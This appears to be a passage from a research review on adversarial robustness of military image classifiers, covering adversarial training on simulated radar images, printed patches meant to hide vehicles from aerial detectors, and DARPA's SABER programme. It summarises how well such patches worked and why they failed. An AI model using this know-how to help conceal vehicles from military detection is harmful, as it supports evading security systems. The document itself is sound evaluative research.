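### Training on simulated radar images

Armies often cannot photograph or scan an opponent's vehicles, so they have reason to train classifiers on simulated images. SAMPLE, a public dataset, pairs real radar images of ten vehicle types with simulations of the same vehicles at the same angles. The real and simulated images still differ slightly because a simulation only approximates the real world, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, a page from DSIAC, a US defence information centre.

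This allows a fairly direct test of claim 3. If natural shifts disturb the same brittle patterns as small perturbations, adversarial training should help a network trained on simulated images recognize real ones. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks on only SAMPLE's simulated images, using several methods, and tested them on the real ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 63.8% to 76.8%. Adding random noise to the images and randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout) did better, at 88.3%.

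Camus and colleagues objected that the SAMPLE dataset makes the task too easy. Its creators had matched their 3D models to the actual vehicles, using notes and photos from the original measurements, and had shifted the real images to line up with the simulated ones. Nobody could do this in the field without already knowing which vehicle was in the image.

They therefore repeated the comparison in two harder settings. In the first, they left SAMPLE's real images unaligned and added other individual vehicles of two types. In the second, they made new simulations from 3D models found on the internet, with errors such as a truck 40 cm too long, and tested on MSTAR. These are the accuracies in percent, where the networks in the last two columns also trained on images shifted at random by up to 5 pixels:

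| Training method | Original SAMPLE | Harder SAMPLE | New simulations, MSTAR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.8 | 38.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training | 76.8 | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3 | 56.3 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5 | 66.1 | 36.9 |

Adversarial training alone raised accuracy by 9 to 13 points in all three settings, and it helped when combined with noise and dropout. In a fuller system that randomly varied the simulated ground, the radar's resolution and other conditions, adversarial training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 66.7%. A larger network and some averaging then raised it to 75.3%.

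This supports claim 3 better than most of the civilian experiments do, because only the training method changes and the test images are real. The shift is not quite natural, since the training images are simulated. It is also uncertain why adversarial training helped. Noise, too, should make a network rely less on faint patterns, yet noise with dropout lowered accuracy by 13 points in the last column. Random shifts of a few pixels, which have little to do with brittle patterns, raised the standard network's accuracy there from 23.5% to 43.1%, a larger gain than adversarial training gave.

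Moayeri and colleagues found that training against L2 attacks makes networks depend more on backgrounds, and Camus and colleagues used an L2 attack in their fuller system. The attack may not have had this effect here because the simulated ground was random and did not help to predict the class. A drone classifier trained on real tanks in a real desert would not have that protection.

The results also don't establish that a small-perturbation test can pick out the better classifier. Camus and colleagues did not report robust accuracy, and they got better results from training with a single-step attack than with projected gradient descent, a stronger attack.

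They also tested how well a network trained on real images recognizes another vehicle of the same type. Accuracy on the T-72 tank fell from 93.4% to 71.6% when the test images showed a different T-72 from the one in the training images. The 99% accuracy usually reported on MSTAR therefore overstates the accuracy to expect on vehicles that an army has never measured, even when the scene stays the same.

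### Printed patches seen from the air

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches on three cars. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They knew everything about the detector and designed the patches using pictures of the street and car park where they filmed. Some patches lay on the car's roof, and others were strips on the ground around it.

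The table shows, in percent, how far the patches reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present. The digital and printed figures use slightly different averages, and the ranges cover different cars, lighting and motion.

| Place and position | Random pattern, digital | Designed patch, digital | Designed patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 29 | 71 | 66–80 |
| Street, ground | 22 | 81 | 25–57 |
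| Car park, roof | 51 | 88 | 25–79 |

The roof patches worked about as well on the real street as they did digitally. The strips on the ground were better than the roof patches digitally but worse in reality. In the car park, the printed patches reduced confidence by 79% on one car but by only 49% and 25% on the others.

Those last two reductions are no larger than the 51% that a random pattern achieved digitally. Du and colleagues did not print any random patterns, so their trial cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering a roof with something colourful. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, have since given a better idea of the difference, though only digitally. A random pattern on the roof lowered their detector's average precision from 56.2 to 20.0, and a designed patch lowered it to 6.0. Most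 of the damage therefore came from having any patch there at all, which does not require a brittle pattern in the network. (The field measurements in their paper are the same as Du and colleagues', so they are not a second trial.)

A trial by researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, had the opposite result. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how they filmed a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert, with printed patches on the vehicle or beside its route. They ran four versions of a detector on the 22 videos, most of them filmed from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

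Applied digitally to drone pictures of a military vehicle, the same kind of patch cut one detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size had no effect. But the detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch mostly made the detector report objects that weren't there, so a buyer who saw only the average precision might have wrongly thought that the patch hid the vehicle.

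Hartnett and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failure. The printed patches caused false detections in close-up phone pictures, and digital patches worked on the desert footage. The researchers suspected that the main problem was scale. In one digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. One printed patch was about one-fortieth the length and width of the area its digital version would have covered in the satellite pictures used to design it.

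That mismatch makes the trial a weak test of what a well-prepared attacker could do. The detectors were also weak, since none had trained on pictures closely matching the desert footage, and the researchers judged some of the results by eye. The trial is therefore compatible with that of Du and colleagues, whose attackers knew the detector and the place and filmed from less than half the height. Neither trial included a detector trained to resist small perturbations, so neither can test claim 4, that physical attackers exploit the same brittle patterns. The trials do show that success on digital images is a poor guide to success from the air, both for comparing one patch with another and for judging patches in general.

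### How feasible the attacks are in war

In a broader RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from US military systems. They concluded that many are infeasible to design and deploy because they require too much knowledge of the target system and depend on impractical ways of reaching it. They also noted that an opponent could instead use established methods that do not involve adversarial examples.

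This reasoning applies to digital perturbations as well. Hartnett and colleagues argued that an intruder in a military network could probably do far more damage in other ways than by adding faint noise to images. They made an exception for cases where one service collects the images and another processes them, since an intruder might alter the images in transit. The drone's data link is one such case. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly describes ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system as often more practical than mathematical ones for someone who already has access.

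Such arguments are a reason to group small-perturbation tests with a system's cybersecurity testing, rather than with trials of how it handles new terrain or painted vehicles. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) is consistent with this, recommending that the US Air Force add attacks on the AI component to traditional cybersecurity tests. It describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. It also cautions that Air Force testing cannot cover every possibility.

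DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to replace such judgments with field evidence. Its SABER programme is meant to attack military AI systems under realistic conditions. The programme's official page, *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with a series of exercises against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should continue into 2027. The public pages contain no results.

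Two features of the design address gaps in the published trials. DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the attacking team must consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras. A printed pattern that works against a colour camera may not affect lidar or a thermal camera. DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about the target, which should show how much an attack depends on knowledge that RAND thought an opponent would usually lack.

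Until such results appear, public evidence from the field remains very limited. The two aerial trials used four civilian vehicles in total and detectors that researchers had assembled from publicly available components. The radar studies used public images of parked vehicles that no opponent was trying to disguise. None of this work tested a fielded military classifier.

Secrecy probably makes attacks on fielded systems look less successful than they are. An army that learned how to fool an opponent's classifier would hide the method so it could keep using it, and an army that found such a weakness in its own classifier would hide that too. Failed attacks are less sensitive, and RAND was able to publish one. The academic literature may be biased the other way, because successful attacks are easier to publish and researchers usually attack models whose details they know. These biases need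 not cancel out, because they affect evidence about different systems. We can therefore infer little from the desert trial about what well-funded attackers have achieved in private, or from the success on the street about how they would fare against a detector they had never seen.
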